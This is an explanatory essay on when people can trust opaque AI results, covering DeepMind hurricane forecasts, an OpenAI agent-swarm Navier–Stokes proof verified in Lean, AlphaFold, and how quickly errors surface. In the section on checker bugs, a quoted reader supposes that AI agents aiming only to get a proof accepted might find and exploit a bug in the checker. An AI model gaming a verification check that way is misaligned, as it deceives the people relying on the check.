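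### How forecasters came to trust it

DeepMind began publishing live forecasts in June 2025, so forecasters could compare them with real storms before depending on them. Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025) reports that the model had the best track and intensity forecasts for that August storm up to three days ahead. In October, Hurricane Melissa's winds reached 185 miles an hour. Four days before landfall, the NHC's forecast of Melissa's track over Jamaica was off by only 11 nautical miles (about 20 km). NOAA, the NHC's parent agency, rated the DeepMind model's track forecasts for Melissa as comparable to the official ones or slightly better. In 2026 the NHC added the model to some of the blends its specialists consult.

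Hurricane forecasts are unusually well suited to building this kind of trust. The model makes its prediction before anyone knows the outcome, and satellites and aircraft soon show where the storm went. The forecast also has no effect on the storm's path. By contrast, a sepsis alert can prompt the tests that lead to a recorded case, and a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

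The record still provides less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. A storm that lasts ten days gets about 40 forecasts, one every six hours, but if the model incorrectly predicts the winds steering that storm, many of the 40 will be wrong for the same reason. Maximum wind speed is also harder to determine than position, and the experts who compile the storm database sometimes have to leave the wind speed blank.

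The specialists still decide which models to trust. Dan Brown, who heads the NHC's forecasting operations, says in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that individual models can "wildly flip" their predictions from one run to the next. Specialists then weigh the models against each other, using their experience of how storms behave. They also study live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's present structure. Brown points out that an algorithm showing a track probability does not do this. The NHC issues the official forecast in its own name and publishes its errors every year.

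Nobody can yet explain why the model predicts intensity so well. Meteorologists had assumed that this required simulating the storm's core in fine detail, which a 28 km grid cannot do. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) calls the explanation "an open research question". One referee argued that the model estimates a storm's strength from the large-scale weather around it, without simulating the core. Forecasters can look at the surrounding winds that the model predicts, which gives them some idea of what would steer the storm along its predicted path, but they cannot tell why the model predicts those winds.

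Physics-based models aren't fully transparent either, even when their equations are known. Doboszewski and Elder cite the philosopher Eric Winsberg's observation that climate modellers do not always understand which features of a model account for its successes and failures. Forecasters were used to judging models by their results long before AI models were available.

### Storms unlike any in the record

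A model's good record on ordinary hurricanes is weaker evidence of how well it will forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data. The equations of physics still apply to such a storm, but a pattern learned from weaker ones may not. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites research from the same year in which physics-based models outperformed AI models on record-breaking weather.

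In Chalumeau and colleagues' own test on 41 tropical cyclones from 2025, a DeepMind weather model called FGN predicted the location better than ECMWF's physics-based system for about 90% of the storms. FGN also placed the areas of strongest wind more accurately, but it tended to underestimate the strength of those winds, which the physics-based system predicted better. An official who ordered evacuations only above a certain wind speed might therefore fail to order a needed one, even if FGN predicted the storm's location exactly.

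WeatherNext Cyclones uses the same method as FGN but predicts intensity separately, using the storm database, so the weakness may not fully carry over. Alet and colleagues argue that their results challenge the view that machine learning does badly on extremes. They can also run 1,000 forecasts instead of the usual 50. An outcome with a 1% chance will be absent from 50 runs about 60% of the time but will almost certainly appear in 1,000. More runs help only if the model gives the outcome roughly the right probability, and they will not produce an unprecedented storm if the model gives it no chance of occurring.

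ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* reports that all the systems it compared still underestimate the peak of some rapidly strengthening storms. The model did well on Melissa, one of the strongest Atlantic hurricanes, which is encouraging, but there are too few such storms to establish a track record. If the AI and physics-based forecasts differ sharply for the next one, forecasters will know that something is wrong but have little evidence about which forecast to trust.

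### Checking a proof without following the search

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. It concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any outside force, such as the push of a propeller. The second equation means that the fluid does not compress. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that when a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, the fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up.

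About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, sending 2.7 million messages. No person could have followed the search as it happened. Rewriting the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and checking it took another 17 hours.

Lean accepts a step only if one of its rules permits it. For a very small example, build the whole numbers from 0 by repeatedly taking the next number, and define addition by two rules:

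n + 0 = n

n + next(m) = next(n + m)

A proof that 2 + 2 = 4 then runs

2 + 2 = 2 + next(1) = next(2 + 1) = next(next(2 + 0)) = next(next(2)) = 4

Each step uses the definition of a number or one of the two rules. If someone left out a "next", no rule would permit that step and the checker would reject the proof. Long proofs work the same way, with many more steps. A small core program does the final checking, and it applies the same rules whether a step came from a professor, an AI agent or a lucky guess.

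People must still check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls this the crucial part that humans have to verify. If the formal statement of the Navier–Stokes problem had omitted the condition that the force be smooth, Lean would have accepted a nearly worthless theorem. Anyone can invent a flow that reaches infinite speed, put it into the equation and calculate the force f needed to produce it. Usually that force will also be infinite or badly behaved. It is hard to find a flow in which the huge terms cancel and leave a smooth force.

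A statement can also be true only because it applies to nothing. Lean would accept a proof that every whole number above 5 and below 3 is prime, because there are no such numbers. A contradiction like this is much harder to spot in a long definition. Mathematicians must therefore read the definitions and the final statement, and check for extra assumptions. This takes expertise, but much less work than following the whole proof, and they can compare the statement with the Clay Institute's official description.

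The checker could have a bug too. In a discussion of *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, one reader thought such bugs were so rare that they appear only in examples designed to exploit them. Another replied that a swarm of AI agents might find and exploit one. That worry is reasonable if the agents' only aim is to get a proof accepted. A second checker, written by other people, would be a good defence because the same trick would have to work on both.

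Outsiders can check a proof only if it is available. In January 2026, a user of a Lean forum asked about someone named Budden, who claimed to have a Lean proof that the Navier–Stokes equations are well behaved. Another user replied that the promised file had not appeared (*Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*, Freeman, 2026). Without it, mathematicians could not verify the claim.

### Where the proof came from

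Checking a proof in Lean can establish that it is correct, but not who had the idea. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent about a year on closely related problems with the help of AI models, including OpenAI's. They were extending a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had produced blow-ups with rough forces. In August 2026 they obtained a blow-up with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, and announced it about 12 hours before OpenAI announced its result.

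OpenAI says it began work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It later realised that the rumours were about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It says that it gave every official version of the Navier–Stokes problem to different groups of agents, and that neither its researchers nor the agents saw the pair's work before the pair released it. OpenAI acknowledges that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the Euler problem with a force, and says that its own proofs differ significantly from theirs.

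Buckmaster found it suspicious that OpenAI had succeeded with the forced version, since hardly anyone else was attempting it. The pair had been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions, and he says staff replied only that the model did not look up user data. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* takes its title from a warning that Buckmaster says came during a meeting with OpenAI employees on 6 September. He has also said that he does not know whether OpenAI used the data and is not accusing anyone.

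OpenAI first said that data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it "cannot rule out" the possibility. Smithsonian Magazine quotes a firmer statement that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way. The two statements are compatible because those two months include the August breakthrough but not the earlier part of the year-long project.

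Part of this dispute is about secrecy rather than complexity. OpenAI should be able to tell from its records whether anyone opened the drafts and whether the sessions were in the training data, and an outside auditor with access to those records could confirm the answer. The question of training would be settled if the sessions were not in the data, but if they were, it would be very hard to tell how much they had helped, because training spreads each example's influence across a huge number of weights.

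The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could also simply have found the idea in Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published work. Quanta Magazine reports that both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on that work. The rumour itself also helped, because it encouraged OpenAI to spend several million dollars on a problem that might otherwise have seemed hopeless.

OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize money, but credit also affects careers and whether researchers are willing to share unfinished work. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the underlying issue as whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished discoveries. A machine-checked proof doesn't show whether the tools are safe to use in this way.

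A correct proof may also leave mathematicians with little new understanding. On 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao used Navier–Stokes to illustrate this danger. In his scenario, as summarised in eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), a company solves the problem through an enormous private search but adds almost nothing to mathematics. Mathematicians can study the written proof that OpenAI published but not the failed attempts, which might have taught them which approaches don't work.

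### Discovering a result and justifying it

Philosophers of science have long distinguished between how someone comes up with an idea and what entitles people to believe it. A chemist may think of a molecule's structure in a dream, but other chemists accept it on the basis of experiments. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, applies this distinction to opaque models. Duede argues that philosophers are too pessimistic about such models because they overlook how scientists use them. If a model only suggests an idea, and scientists then justify it by other means, the model's opacity need not weaken the result.

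The Navier–Stokes proof fits this description almost perfectly. The agents discovered the result, but its justification is in the proof, which would be just as valid if OpenAI deleted the model.

People must decide whether to evacuate before they can check a hurricane forecast against the storm's actual path, so their reason to trust it has to come from the model's record on earlier storms. Doboszewski and Elder describe a view called computational reliabilism, which holds that researchers may believe a system's results if the process behind them gives trustworthy results most of the time. Researchers can do this without knowing how the process works, as long as they know that the next case is enough like the earlier ones, which is why an unprecedented storm is a problem.

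AlphaFold lies between the two. Biologists can test any of its predicted protein structures by experiment, but they will never test all of the more than 200 million. Its reputation rests partly on a regular competition in which research groups predict structures and judges compare the predictions with experimental results. According to Beisbart, AlphaFold won in 2018, and its successor did so well in 2020 that observers expected a revolution in biology.

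How much AlphaFold's opacity matters depends on how a biologist uses its predictions. If she uses a predicted structure to choose which drug to test first, she is using it for discovery, and an error will probably waste some laboratory time. If she cites the structure as established fact, she is relying on AlphaFold's record to justify it. When the protein is unlike those in the competition, an error could then remain in the literature until someone happens to check the structure by experiment.

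### How soon an error would show

These examples differ in how quickly, cheaply and completely people would discover a mistake. The table puts them in rough order, with two medical systems for comparison:

| Output | When an error would show | What it takes to find it | How many errors would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step in a Lean proof | Before anyone relies on it | Computer time | Practically all |
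| Hurricane track forecast | Within days | Observations that agencies make anyway | Nearly all |
| AlphaFold structure | When someone does the experiment, if ever | Laboratory work on that protein | Those that someone tests |
| AI-supported mammogram reading | Up to two years later | Follow-up, and a large trial to compare methods | Some missed cancers, but rarely their cause |
| Hospital sepsis score | Years after adoption, in Epic's case | Staff who match scores with patients' records | Depends on how they define sepsis |

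The first two rows differ in whether people can check an output before they act on it. Mathematicians can wait for Lean to finish before they build on a theorem, but people find out that a hurricane forecast was wrong when the storm arrives somewhere else. By then, residents there may have lost their chance to leave. Checking forecasts afterwards makes the next one more trustworthy, but it can't correct the one that people have already acted on.

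The order also applies only to particular questions about a system. The steps of OpenAI's proof belong in the top row, but a false account of where its ideas came from might never be discovered, because only OpenAI holds the records needed to detect it.
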